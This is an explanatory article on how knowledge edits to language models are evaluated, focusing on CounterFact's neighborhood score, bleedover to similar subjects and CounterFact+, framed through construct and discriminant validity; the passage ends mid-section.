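# What Edits That Spread to Similar Subjects Show About a Language Model's Knowledge

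## What is a knowledge edit, and what would discriminant validity mean for one?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine those probabilities. Because the training text contains many facts, the model learns to complete many factual sentences correctly. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which GPT reliably continues with "Seattle". A knowledge edit is a targeted change to a trained model, meant to replace one such fact with another.

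Knowledge edits are useful in practice because facts go out of date. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out that a model trained in 2019 might still favor Theresa May over Boris Johnson as British prime minister, and retraining a large model to correct one answer is very expensive. Edits can also help researchers study how a model stores facts. Meng, Bau and their co-authors built their editor for this purpose and say they do not intend it for large-scale use. In this kind of research, an edit's side effects matter as much as its success. If a change aimed at one person's mother tongue also alters the answer for somebody else, either the tool was too imprecise or the investigators misjudged what they were changing.

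### One fact, before and after

Researchers in this field write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, or (s, r, o). For example, the fact that the French film actress Danielle Darrieux spoke French as her mother tongue becomes (Danielle Darrieux, mother tongue, French). The edit replaces this with (Danielle Darrieux, mother tongue, English). The example comes from CounterFact, a 2022 dataset of 21,919 false facts for editing into models, and *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) still uses it. The new fact is deliberately false. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* that a false fact makes it more evident that the new answer comes from the edit and not from the model's training.

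Researchers cannot read the triple directly from the network, but they can observe how the model completes a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is". If P denotes the model's probabilities before the edit and P* those after it, the edit succeeds by CounterFact's standard when P*(English) is greater than P*(French). That comparison covers only two words out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and it presumes that the model preferred the true answer before the edit. On the CounterFact records that Meng and colleagues used, the unedited GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, already gave the false object the higher probability in 22.2% of cases, so the edit had no correct answer to overturn in those cases.

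Stating the new fact in the prompt can make the model answer "English" without changing its weights. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* reproduces such a prompt for Darrieux, made up of worked examples. In some examples the new fact decides the answer, and in others it should not. In one of the latter, Jan Wils's mother tongue becomes Italian, but Johan Daisne remains a native speaker of Dutch. Unlike a prompt, a change to the weights stays in place for every later question, including questions about people nobody had in mind when making the edit.

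### What an edit has to do

Papers on knowledge editing use the same three requirements for an edit, under different names. Mitchell and colleagues call them reliability, generality and locality, while Meng, Bau and their co-authors call them efficacy, generalization and specificity.

After the edit, the model has to answer "English" to the prompt used for the edit. It also has to give that answer when the prompt is paraphrased, because a model that says "English" only after one exact sentence has just memorized that sentence. Finally, the edit must not change the model's answers about other facts.

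Paraphrases need their own test because an editor can succeed on the original prompt and fail on a rewording. In the GPT-2 XL experiments of Meng and colleagues, a constrained form of fine-tuning made the new object more probable than the old one for 99.1% of the edited prompts but only 48.7% of the paraphrases. Some paraphrases also require a small inference. *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Large Language Model Editing* (2024) lists "Where Danielle Darrieux is from, people speak the language of" as a paraphrase for the Darrieux edit. Strictly, that sentence is about her country, and a native English speaker can come from France.

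Researchers differ in which other facts they check. Mitchell, Lin and their co-authors use randomly sampled questions, such as which team Messi plays for. CounterFact uses neighbors, which are other subjects that share the edited subject's old answer. Montesquieu and the politician Michel Rocard, for example, are neighbors of Darrieux because they are also native speakers of French. An unintended change to a neighbor's answer is called bleedover. Neighbors are preferable because an edit to Darrieux is more likely to disturb them than to disturb an unrelated fact about football.

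Papers on model editing use "neighborhood" in different senses. The "equivalence neighborhood" of Mitchell and colleagues consists of rewordings of the edited question, whose answers should change. CounterFact's neighborhood prompts are about other subjects, and their answers should stay the same. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) calls prompts about other subjects "locality prompts" and uses "neighborhood prompts" for sentences related to the edited subject. For an edit that changes a man's mother tongue from Dutch to English, it lists a control prompt about Charlie Chaplin's native language. The correct answer was already English, so this prompt cannot show that English has spread to other subjects.

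### The editors

Four editing methods recur in this literature.

Fine-tuning resumes ordinary training on the new statement until the model predicts "English". The constrained version, written FT-L or FT+L, also limits how much any single weight can change.

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats one feed-forward layer in the middle of the network as a lookup table. In this table, the key is a vector read at the last token of the subject's name, and it retrieves the value, a vector of stored properties. ROME computes the key for "Danielle Darrieux" and a value that leads the model to answer "English", then writes the pair into the layer with a rank-one change to its weight matrix.

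Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced MEMIT in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. MEMIT extends ROME by spreading each change over several layers, six in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. It can write thousands of facts at once, whereas ROME writes one at a time.

MEND first trains small auxiliary networks to turn the weight change that fine-tuning on a single example would make into a more targeted one. This training penalizes edits that miss the new answer or change the model's output on unrelated inputs.

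*SWEA* (2024) shows how GPT-J continued "Danielle Darrieux was born in" after various methods had edited the model to give her mother tongue as English. The continuation was "London, England" with MEMIT and "France" with GRACE. ROME produced a string of broken characters, and a version of fine-tuning made the model repeat the word "English". These are single samples, so they are examples rather than measurements of the methods' effects. The garbled ones show why papers usually monitor fluency as well. The MEMIT sample is harder to interpret, because an English mother tongue doesn't imply a London birth. Either the edit carried over to a related fact about the same woman, as a change to a belief about her might, or it made English-sounding answers more likely whenever her name appears.

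### Construct validity

Psychologists have long dealt with a similar uncertainty. They can't observe depression, intelligence or shyness directly, so they measure something else, such as answers to a questionnaire, and argue that the answers reflect the trait. The trait is called the construct, and the questionnaire has construct validity to the extent that the argument is sound.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, set out two kinds of evidence for such an argument. Convergent validity is evidence that measures which should agree do agree, and discriminant validity is evidence that measures which should differ do differ. A researcher needs both, because a depression questionnaire can agree with every other measure of distress and still fail to single out depression. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity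 of Predictive Algorithms*, uses the same example. Depression and anxiety often occur together, so a tool built to measure one may measure the other better, and the patient may then get the wrong treatment.

The matrix in the title of the 1959 paper is a table of correlations for several traits, each measured by several methods. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* gives ratings by parents, peers and teachers as examples of methods. In an invented example, patients fill in one questionnaire for depression and another for anxiety, and a clinician rates them on both. The depression questionnaire correlates at 0.6 with the clinician's rating of depression, which is respectable convergence. But it correlates more strongly, at 0.7, with the anxiety questionnaire, which measures a different trait by the same method. Part of what the questionnaires measure is probably how patients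 fill in forms, such as a readiness to tick any complaint listed. Psychologists call this a method effect.

### Two accounts of what the edit changed

In editing, the construct is what the model holds about Danielle Darrieux. Different questions about her mother tongue, and different names for her, are different ways of measuring it. After the edit, the answers should all change to "English" (convergent validity), while answers about neighbors should stay the same (discriminant validity). The most useful part of the comparison is the method effect, which corresponds to the way a name is written. Two people with similar-looking names are like two traits measured by the same questionnaire. If the answers about both people change after an edit to one, the likely cause is the similarity of their names.

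A formula helps to separate the possible accounts. Let n be the name by which a question about someone's mother tongue refers to its subject, and let Δ(n) be the amount by which the edit raises the log-odds of "English" over "French" in the answer:

Δ(n) = log [P*(English) / P*(French)] − log [P(English) / P(French)]

On the entity hypothesis, the edit changed a record about an individual, so Δ(n) depends on whom n refers to. It is large for any name the model treats as a name for Darrieux, and close to zero for anyone else's name, however similar the spelling.

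Under the string hypothesis, the edit changed how the model responds to strings that resemble "Danielle Darrieux". Δ(n) then depends on whether n, as written, shares a surname, a first name, an ending or a run of tokens with the edited name. Two names that resemble hers equally should shift equally, regardless of whom they refer to.

| Subject of the question | Same person? | Similar name? | Entity hypothesis | String hypothesis |
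|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danielle Darrieux, question reworded | Yes | Identical | Moves | Moves |
| Darrieux under an alias with no words in common | Yes | No | Moves | Stays |
| Marie Darrieussecq, French novelist | No | Yes | Stays | Moves |
| Michel Rocard, French politician | No | No | Stays | Stays |

Only the two middle rows distinguish the hypotheses, and CounterFact's usual tests fall mostly in the other two. Meng, Bau and their co-authors designed the dataset to distinguish robust storage of a fact from "superficial regurgitation of target words", and its paraphrases do catch a model that has merely learned one sentence. But each paraphrase puts the subject's name into a ready-made template, so only the wording around the name changes, and both hypotheses predict a high score. Most neighbors are uninformative because their names don't resemble Darrieux's, since CounterFact picks them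 for sharing a fact with Darrieux, regardless of name. A few names may still be similar by chance: "Montesquieu" and "Darrieux" end almost alike.

Darrieux is a poor subject for testing whether an edit carries over to an alias, because people nearly always call her by the same name. Montesquieu would be better, because he was also known as Charles-Louis de Secondat. If someone edited Montesquieu's mother tongue and the answer for Secondat stayed French, the result would count against the entity hypothesis only if the model had already connected the two names. Otherwise, it would have no single record for the edit to change.

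Neither hypothesis in its pure form allows the answer for Michel Rocard to change. Such a change would mean that the edit followed something Rocard shares with Darrieux other than a name, such as being French and well known. Bleedover is therefore evidence against the entity hypothesis, and it supports the string hypothesis only when it is greater for neighbors with similar names than for otherwise comparable neighbors without them. The string hypothesis also needs a fixed definition of resemblance that an investigator can apply to the names before making the edit. If "resembling" can mean "similar in the network's internal activations", every case of bleedover confirms the hypothesis and it has no content left. Both hypotheses could also be partly right, with a large shift for everything that refers to Darrieux and a smaller one for names that look like hers.

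Experiments on recall gave some initial reason to take the string hypothesis seriously. To find out where a model recalls a fact, Meng and colleagues added noise to its representation of the subject's name, which disrupted the answer, and then restored internal activations one location at a time to see which brought the answer back. On average over 1,000 statements, the decisive location inside the name was its last token. But for the maker of Windows Media Player it was the word "Windows", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died it was mainly "Madame", a title she shared with many other Frenchwomen. These are a few hand-picked cases of recall in an unedited model. They make it plausible that a model can recall a fact from part of a name, but they don't show that edits spread to other subjects whose names share that part.

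The same paper also contains contrary evidence. After an edit that placed Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond. The edit thus connected with information the model already had about Scotland, rather than only making it repeat the target word. But the prompt contained the words "Liberty Island", so we again can't tell whether the edit attached to the island or to its name.

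### Where the analogy strains

In Campbell and Fiske's method, a researcher gives the tests to many people and checks whether scores on one correlate with scores on another. An edit involves a single model with no natural variation, so the experimenter changes something and observes what else changes. Averages are taken over edits rather than individuals, for instance over 7,500 CounterFact records on GPT-2 XL.

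Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied the classical version directly to AI in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, with models in place of Campbell and Fiske's people. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. Rankings from benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as strongly as rankings from benchmarks for the same capability. However, a third factor can produce such agreement. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the ability which standard statistical models extract from benchmark scores is often little more than the size of the language model. An edit avoids this problem because the model is the same size before and after, so if its answer about Rocard changes, the edit changed it.

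An edit also has a problem that questionnaires do not. When two questionnaires fail to discriminate, the fault lies with the questionnaires or the theory of the traits, but when an edit to Darrieux spreads to Darrieussecq, the fault may lie with the editing method, which could have made too broad a change to a model that represented the two women distinctly. ROME and MEMIT choose where to write using a key taken from the end of the name, so spread between similar names may partly reflect that design. Some change in neighboring subjects may also be legitimate, just as a valid measure of depression will correlate somewhat with one of anxiety because the two are related. How much change is legitimate depends on whether validity is a matter of causes or of a network of connected facts, which theorists dispute.

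A closer model for the neighbor test is the negative control, which Coston discusses alongside discriminant validity. Someone studying the effect of a law may run the same analysis on the years before it came into force. If an "effect" appears in those years, something is wrong with the study. Neighbors serve the same purpose for an edit, because the edit should not affect them. Coston also adopts a condition from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, that a test makes a claim more credible only if it would probably have exposed the flaw if there were one. If the model still gives French as Michel Rocard's mother tongue after the edit, that tells us little about the edit's precision unless a leak would have changed that answer.

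## How does CounterFact measure spread to similar subjects, and what did it find?

Before CounterFact, researchers usually tested specificity by asking an edited model about randomly chosen facts. Many took these facts from zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), a question-answering dataset. In the sample zsRE record that Meng and colleagues print, the edit concerns the year the Panzer 58, a tank, entered service. The control question is about an unrelated date, when the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike, ended.

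Accuracy on controls like this one hardly changes after an edit. Meng and colleagues tested seven versions of various editors on 10,000 zsRE records with GPT-2 XL. The unedited model answered 24.2% of the control questions correctly. After editing, it answered between 23.2% and 24.9% correctly, with a margin of error of half a point. Plain fine-tuning lowered the score by only one point, and one editor appeared to raise it slightly.

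Meng and colleagues attribute this to sampling, since randomly chosen subjects are rarely the related ones where bleedover is likely. The test also misses damage because GPT-2 XL answered three quarters of the control questions wrong before any edit, and an edit can't lower the score on a question the model already got wrong.

### Building the neighborhood prompts

CounterFact replaces the random questions with questions about neighbors. Each record begins with a true triple from ParaRel, an earlier dataset that supplies hand-written sentence templates for each relation. One record starts from (Gazi University, headquarters, Ankara) and the template "The headquarters of {} is in", where the subject's name fills the gap. Meng and colleagues draw the false object from the other objects that ParaRel lists for the same relation, so it is always the same kind of thing as the true one, such as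 another city or another language. For Gazi University, they drew Glasgow.

CounterFact's neighbors come from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They are other subjects that have the same relation to the object that the edit replaces. For Gazi University, these are other organizations with headquarters in Ankara. Their names are put into the templates for that relation, and ten of the resulting prompts are sampled. The ten for Gazi University cover nine subjects: two television channels, a bank, an airline, the Turkish intelligence service, two football clubs, the Turkish Red Crescent and the Turkish Historical Society. The bank appears twice, in different wordings.

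The dataset has 82,650 distinct neighborhood prompts for its 21,919 records. Each record uses ten, so the average prompt appears in between two and three records.

Meng and colleagues chose neighbors this way because they expected such subjects to lie close to the edited one in the model's internal activations, so an edit would be more likely to affect them. Their evidence for this is indirect, since it consists of the new prompts showing differences between editors that zsRE could not show. The query checks only that the two subjects share a fact.

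It also doesn't check whether the model knows that fact. *MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a record that changes the owner of Bing Videos from Microsoft to Google. One of its neighbors is the game studio id Software, whose parent company Microsoft bought in 2021. GPT-2 XL came out in 2019, so it could not have learned this. Another neighbor is the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, which has many corporate shareholders, so "Microsoft" is at best part of the correct answer. No unedited model should be expected to score 100% on such prompts, so every edited model's score needs the unedited model's score beside it.

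### Scoring one record

For each neighborhood prompt, the test compares two probabilities in the edited model, that of the old object (still correct for the neighbor) and that of the new one. The Neighborhood Score (NS) is the share of prompts on which the old object is more probable. The Neighborhood Magnitude (NM) is the average size of the gap. With P* for the edited model's probabilities and m for the number of prompts:

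NS = (number of prompts with P*(old) > P*(new)) / m

NM = (sum over prompts of P*(old) − P*(new)) / m

The table below scores the Gazi University record by hand. The prompts are real, but the probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Neighborhood prompt | P*(Ankara) | P*(Glasgow) | Difference | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The headquarter of TRT Haber is located in | 6% | 1% | +5 | Yes |
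| Agricultural Bank is headquartered in | 1% | 3% | −2 | No |
| TRT Avaz is based in | 5% | 1% | +4 | Yes |
| AnadoluJet's headquarters are in | 4% | 2% | +2 | Yes |
| The headquarters of National Intelligence Organization is in | 3% | 4% | −1 | No |
| The headquarter of MKE Ankaragücü is in | 30% | 1% | +29 | Yes |
| The headquarters of Agricultural Bank is in | 2% | 1% | +1 | Yes |
| The headquarter of Turkish Red Crescent is located in | 9% | 2% | +7 | Yes |
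| Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in | 7% | 8% | −1 | No |
| Gençlerbirliği S.K. is headquartered in | 5% | 1% | +4 | Yes |

Seven of the ten prompts pass, so NS is 70%. The differences add up to 48 percentage points, so NM is 4.8 points.

More than half of that total comes from one football club, Ankaragücü. The club's name contains "Ankara", so a model could find the right answer in the prompt without knowing anything about the club. Such a prompt is easy to pass, so passing it gives little evidence about whether the edit left the model's knowledge of the club unchanged.

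NS is also unaffected by any change that doesn't reverse the order of the two objects. Suppose that before the edit, the model gave Ankara a 20% probability and Glasgow 0.1% on the Turkish Red Crescent prompt. The edit has then multiplied the odds of Glasgow against Ankara by about 44, a shift Δ of 3.8 in the log-odds measure introduced earlier, but the prompt still passes. NM reflects some of this change, because the gap for that prompt shrinks from 19.9 points to 7. But NM depends heavily on how confident the model was before the edit, so a few prompts where it was very confident can dominate the average.

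### The 2022 results

Meng and colleagues tested their editors on 7,500 CounterFact records with GPT-2 XL, making one edit at a time. The last column below shows each editor's NS minus the unedited model's NS.

| Editor | New answer on edited prompt | New answer on paraphrases | NS | NM | Change in NS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 5.0 | |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 4.2 | −2.7 |
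| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 3.7 | −5.2 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 3.5 | −7.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | −6.2 | −37.7 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | −11.6 | −40.2 |
| KE | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | −11.0 | −47.2 |
| KE-CF | 99.9 | 95.8 | 6.9 | −63.2 | −71.2 |
| MEND-CF | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | −69.9 | −72.6 |

Knowledge Neurons looks for neurons associated with a fact and changes their weights. KE (Knowledge Editor) is an earlier editor. Like MEND, it trains an auxiliary network to produce weight changes. The suffix CF marks versions of KE and MEND whose auxiliary networks Meng and colleagues trained on CounterFact records.

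Plain fine-tuning caused a drop of almost 38 points on CounterFact, compared with one point on zsRE. The drop was even steeper on GPT-J, which Meng and colleagues tested with 2,000 records. Fine-tuning left it with an NS of 10.3, against 83.0 for the unedited model. This doesn't necessarily mean that the larger model is more easily damaged, because they fine-tuned layer 21 of GPT-J but layer 1 of GPT-2 XL. ROME and constrained fine-tuning had nearly the same NS on GPT-J (78.9 and 78.6), but ROME scored 99.1% on paraphrases and constrained fine-tuning only 47.9%.

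The test is most informative about MEND-CF. On the edited prompts and paraphrases alone, it was among the best editors in the study, and training it on CounterFact had raised its paraphrase score from 65.4% to 97.0%. The neighborhood prompts show that it achieved this with edits that also spread to similar subjects. On 94.5% of these prompts, the edited model failed to prefer the correct object, and on average it gave the new object a probability about 70 points higher than the correct one. For example, an edit that moved Gazi University to Glasgow would have moved most of Ankara's other institutions there too.

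However, a model can get a high NS without learning the new fact. The unedited model has the highest NS in the table, and Knowledge Neurons scores higher than constrained fine-tuning mainly because it rarely installs the new fact. Meng and colleagues therefore combine the scores for the edited prompt, the paraphrases and the neighbors in a harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low. ROME gets 89.2 on this combined score, Knowledge Neurons 35.6 and the unedited model 30.5.

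The unedited scores also indicate that the neighbors are well-matched controls. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL gave a higher probability to the true object than to the false one on 77.8% of the prompts to be edited and 78.1% of the neighborhood prompts. For GPT-J, the figures were 83.7% and 83.0%. Since the two sets of prompts were about equally hard for each model, a choice of difficult neighbors can't explain the later drop in NS.

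These results are from 2022 and come from models that are small by today's standards. They show what the test can detect, but they are a poor guide to how much a typical edit spreads in a current model.

Meng and colleagues also give an example from generated text. They edited GPT-2 XL so that Pierre Curie's area of work became medicine, then prompted it about Robert Millikan, also a physicist. Before the edit, the model had wrongly described Millikan as an astronomer. After an edit with KE, it wrote that he worked in medicine and had attended medical school. After an edit with MEND, it wrote that he studied the immune system. A fine-tuned model gave his field as "the physical and biological aspects of the human mind". (The figure labels this sample as plain fine-tuning, but the paper's text attributes it to constrained fine-tuning.) After an edit with ROME, the model still placed Millikan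 in astronomy. These are single samples, but they help illustrate the scores.

### What a neighbor shares with the edited subject

Millikan's name, like those of most CounterFact neighbors, doesn't resemble the edited subject's, so similar names are unlikely to explain why the edit also changed his field to medicine. A low NS counts against the entity hypothesis but doesn't show why the edit spread. The edit may have made "medicine" more likely whenever a prompt asks for somebody's area of work, almost regardless of the subject. Or it may have spread to people whom the model represents as similar to Curie, such as other physicists.

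Testing the edited model on an economist would help tell these explanations apart. If the probability of "medicine" rises as much for the economist as for Millikan, the edit probably attached to the relation. If it rises only for Millikan, similarity between the subjects is the better explanation. CounterFact doesn't allow this comparison because all of a record's neighbors share the old object, so every neighbor of Curie in such a record is a physicist.

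The simplest explanation for MEND-CF's result is that the edited model responds to the relation, because so few neighbors of any kind were unaffected. A middling average score, such as MEND's 37.9, could come from either kind of spread or a mixture of both.

The existing prompts allow a rough check of whether an edit attaches partly to the wording of the sentence. In the Gazi University record, two neighborhood prompts use the edit's exact template, "The headquarters of {} is in", and the other eight are worded differently. If the new object's probability rose more on those two, that would mean the edit had attached partly to the wording. The published NS averages over all ten prompts, so it can't be used for this check.

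A high score can also be misleading, because an edit could get a perfect result on this record while spreading exactly as the string hypothesis predicts. Suppose an edit made the model answer "Glasgow" for every institution whose name begins with "Gazi". It would pass on the edited prompt and both paraphrases, which all contain the full name, and on the nine neighbors, none of which has a name like that. The subject most at risk would be Gaziantep University, which shares one whole word and the beginning of another with Gazi University. But it is in Gaziantep, so the query for organizations in Ankara can never return it as a neighbor.

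A neighbor can share both the name and the fact with the edited subject. For example, Bing Maps belongs to Microsoft and would qualify for the Bing Videos record, but the ten prompts in that record don't include it or any other product called Bing. Such neighbors are included only by chance, and NS gives them no extra weight.

ROME's 75.4 therefore rules out the crude kind of spread that MEND-CF produced. It is compatible with an edit to Pierre Curie that leaves every other person alone, and also with one that changes Marie Curie along with him. For discriminant validity this is a serious gap. (Prompts that mention the edited subject, which CounterFact+ adds, put the neighbors under more pressure but leave the choice of neighbors as it was.)

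### The score in 2025 and 2026

NS is still a standard measure, usually called "specificity" or "neighborhood success". Meng and colleagues tested the model after one edit, but in recent papers, researchers make hundreds or thousands of edits in the same model before testing it.

In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. Their editor removes the part of each weight change that would affect a large sample of stored facts. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 edits. Their filter, REVIVE, can be added to other editors and protects the directions in a weight matrix that matter most for the model's general abilities. Gu and colleagues made 1,000 edits in two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks.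 The test requires access to a model's weights, so all of these results come from models with published weights.

| Source | Model | Edits | NS, unedited | NS, comparison editor | NS, proposed editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | 2,000 | 78.53 | MEMIT: 60.50 | AlphaEdit: 66.39 |
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-J | 2,000 | 83.11 | MEMIT: 63.64 | AlphaEdit: 75.48 |
| Fang and colleagues | LLaMA3-8B | 2,000 | 89.48 | MEMIT: 51.56 | AlphaEdit: 67.88 |
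| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-J | 10,000 | 83.50 | AlphaEdit: 60.80 | AlphaEdit with REVIVE: 67.35 |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaMA3-8B | 10,000 | 89.73 | AlphaEdit: 52.31 | AlphaEdit with REVIVE: 60.19 |
| Gu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,000 | 84.45 | Constrained fine-tuning: 71.48 | MoEEdit: 80.97 |
| Gu and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | 1,000 | 84.53 | Constrained fine-tuning: 59.75 | MoEEdit: 81.09 |

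The unedited scores differ by as much as 11 points between models, so a raw NS means little without them. AlphaEdit has similar scores on GPT-2 XL (66.39) and LLaMA3-8B (67.88), but GPT-2 XL lost 12 points from its unedited score and LLaMA3-8B lost almost 22.

The numbers aren't comparable with those of 2022 either. ROME scored 75.4 on GPT-2 XL after single edits and 52.68 after the 2,000 edits Fang and colleagues made. That drop combines the spread of one edit with the accumulated damage from all the others. With thousands of edits, a neighbor in one record may also be the edited subject of another, so the test could count an intended change as damage.

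Many of the low scores in these experiments are close to 50 because NS compares two words, so a model that had lost everything it knew about both would still get about half the comparisons right. This seems to have happened to GPT-2 XL when it was edited with MEND. After 2,000 edits, it scored 50.80 on the edited prompts, 50.80 on paraphrases and 49.20 on neighbors, and it answered none of the zsRE questions correctly. A score near 50 after a long series of edits is therefore more likely to mean general breakdown than the spread of particular facts. MEND-CF's score of 5.5 is too far below chance to come from general breakdown, so its edits must have pushed neighbors toward the new object.

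In the same results, LLaMA3-8B's score on the unrelated zsRE questions fell from 31.89 to 0.69 after 2,000 edits with ROME. So random controls can detect when a model breaks down altogether, but they miss the narrower damage that a single edit does to similar subjects.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a high NS can be trivial if the edits fail to change the model. Their example is NSE, which scored 86.12 on LLaMA3-8B after 10,000 edits, only 3.6 points below the unedited model. The score fell to 65.72 when they added REVIVE. Failed edits explain NSE's high score only in part, because NSE had installed the new answer on 77.59% of the edited prompts, up from 7.02% in the unedited model. It mostly failed to carry the answer over to paraphrases, where it reached 44.42%, compared with 92.28% with REVIVE. NSE's edits were thus narrow, much like those of constrained fine-tuning in 2022.

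MoEEdit's result on GPT-OSS-20B calls for the same caution. The edited model's NS is within four points of the unedited model's, but it gave the new answer on 44.10% of paraphrases, compared with 58.40% after plain fine-tuning. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, MoEEdit did well on both measures. The edited model gave the new answer on 94.10% of paraphrases, and its NS was 3.5 points below the unedited model's.

The meaning of "specificity" also depends on the dataset. For CounterFact, Fang and colleagues and Gu and colleagues compare the probabilities of two objects, but for zsRE they use top-1 accuracy, a much stricter rule that requires the expected answer to be the single most probable continuation. In the invented example above, the model gave Ankara 9% after "The headquarter of Turkish Red Crescent is located in". That is enough to beat Glasgow, but an ordinary word such as "the" could easily be more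 probable than either, and Ankara would then fail the top-1 test. The two measures appear in neighboring columns under one heading, where the unedited LLaMA3-8B scores 89.48 on CounterFact and 31.89 on zsRE.

Some of the printed definitions are also wrong. Fang and colleagues describe the CounterFact score as the share of neighborhood prompts on which the model gives the correct fact a higher probability, but their formula reverses the inequality and counts the prompts on which the new object is more probable. Gu and colleagues reverse both the formula and the description.

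The scores before editing show that both groups computed the usual quantity. Under the formula as printed, the unedited Qwen3-30B-A3B would have preferred the false object for 84.45% of the neighbors, even though it preferred the false object for only 13.30% of the subjects to be edited. Anyone who implements the printed formula will get roughly 100 minus the intended score and will rank the most damaging editor first.

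## What do CounterFact+ and neighborhood KL divergence detect that the original score misses?

CounterFact's neighborhood prompts mention the neighbor but not the edited subject. But in ordinary text, a sentence about one French celebrity often follows a sentence about another. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found that an edited model can pass the original test and still fail when the prompt also mentions the edited subject.

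### The Louvre example

After ROME was used to edit GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters, to place the Louvre in Rome, the model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" when a mention of the Louvre came first. The example goes back to a hackathon project. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the project's prompt, "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from". The completion was again "Rome". The prompt doesn't contain that word, so the model can't have copied it from there.

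Obama isn't a neighbor of the Louvre in CounterFact's sense, because he doesn't share the fact that the edit replaced. Their names aren't similar either. The original test would therefore never include a prompt about him.

Mentioning the Louvre also raised the model's scores for words related to Rome, such as "Vatican", and the highest score in the vocabulary. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues take this as a sign that the edit did more than swap "Paris" for "Rome" where Paris used to be the answer. They call such edits "loud facts". *But is it really in Rome* reports a rough count consistent with this. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, GPT-2 mentioned Rome in connection with it much more often than it had mentioned Paris before. The pattern was less clear with other cities.

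These examples are hand-picked, but they show two gaps in the original test. Its prompts don't mention the edited subject, and its scores compare only the probabilities of the old and new objects, so a surge in the probability of "Vatican" isn't counted. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues designed CounterFact+ to address the first gap and neighborhood KL divergence to address the second.

### Stating the edit before the question

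CounterFact+ uses the same records and neighbors as CounterFact, but it puts a sentence stating the edit before each neighborhood prompt:

- CounterFact: "The native language of Montesquieu is"
- CounterFact+: "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is"

The correct continuation is still "French", because the added sentence is about somebody else. Scoring doesn't change either.

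The table gives the Neighborhood Score for GPT-J after single edits, as a fraction (0.83 means 83% of prompts pass). The last column is each editor's drop minus the unedited model's drop.

| Editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Fall | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 | |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

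With the extra sentence in place, the models edited with ROME and MEMIT preferred the false object for most neighbors. But the unedited model's score also fell by 0.20. Without correcting for this, a reader would attribute ROME's entire fall of 0.46 to the edit, which accounts for only a little over half of it.

The subtraction assumes that the added sentence would have lowered an edited model's score by as much as it lowered the unedited model's. This is a simplification, since a score can't fall below zero and a drop from 0.30 to 0.10 may reflect a larger change than one from 0.60 to 0.40. Log-odds correct for this, and on that scale the extra losses are about 1.0 for ROME, 0.9 for MEMIT and 0.1 for constrained fine-tuning. The order is the same, and the gap between fine-tuning and the other two is still wide.

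The ranking of the editors also changes. On GPT-J, MEMIT has the best CounterFact score and ROME ties with constrained fine-tuning, but on CounterFact+ constrained fine-tuning comes first and ROME last. On GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning moves from last place (0.71, behind MEMIT's 0.77 and ROME's 0.76) to first (0.38, ahead of MEMIT's 0.32 and ROME's 0.14). *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) found a similar pattern in a small independent test, which applied the stricter score to 150 CounterFact facts. ROME had poor specificity, and constrained fine-tuning had the best overall result, mainly because of its specificity.

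This doesn't make constrained fine-tuning the better editor, because its edits often fail to carry over to paraphrases and so are also less likely to spread to other subjects. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues add the same caveat.

### Why the added sentence hurts an unedited model

Language models tend to repeat words already in the prompt. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) calls this tendency contextual entrainment and reports it in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. It appeared even when the context consisted of randomly sampled words. False statements had a significantly greater effect.

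*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the effect as a change in log-probability. Let c be the added context, q the question, w a word and π the model's probability for the next word:

Δ log π(w | c, q) = log π(w | c, q) − log π(w | q)

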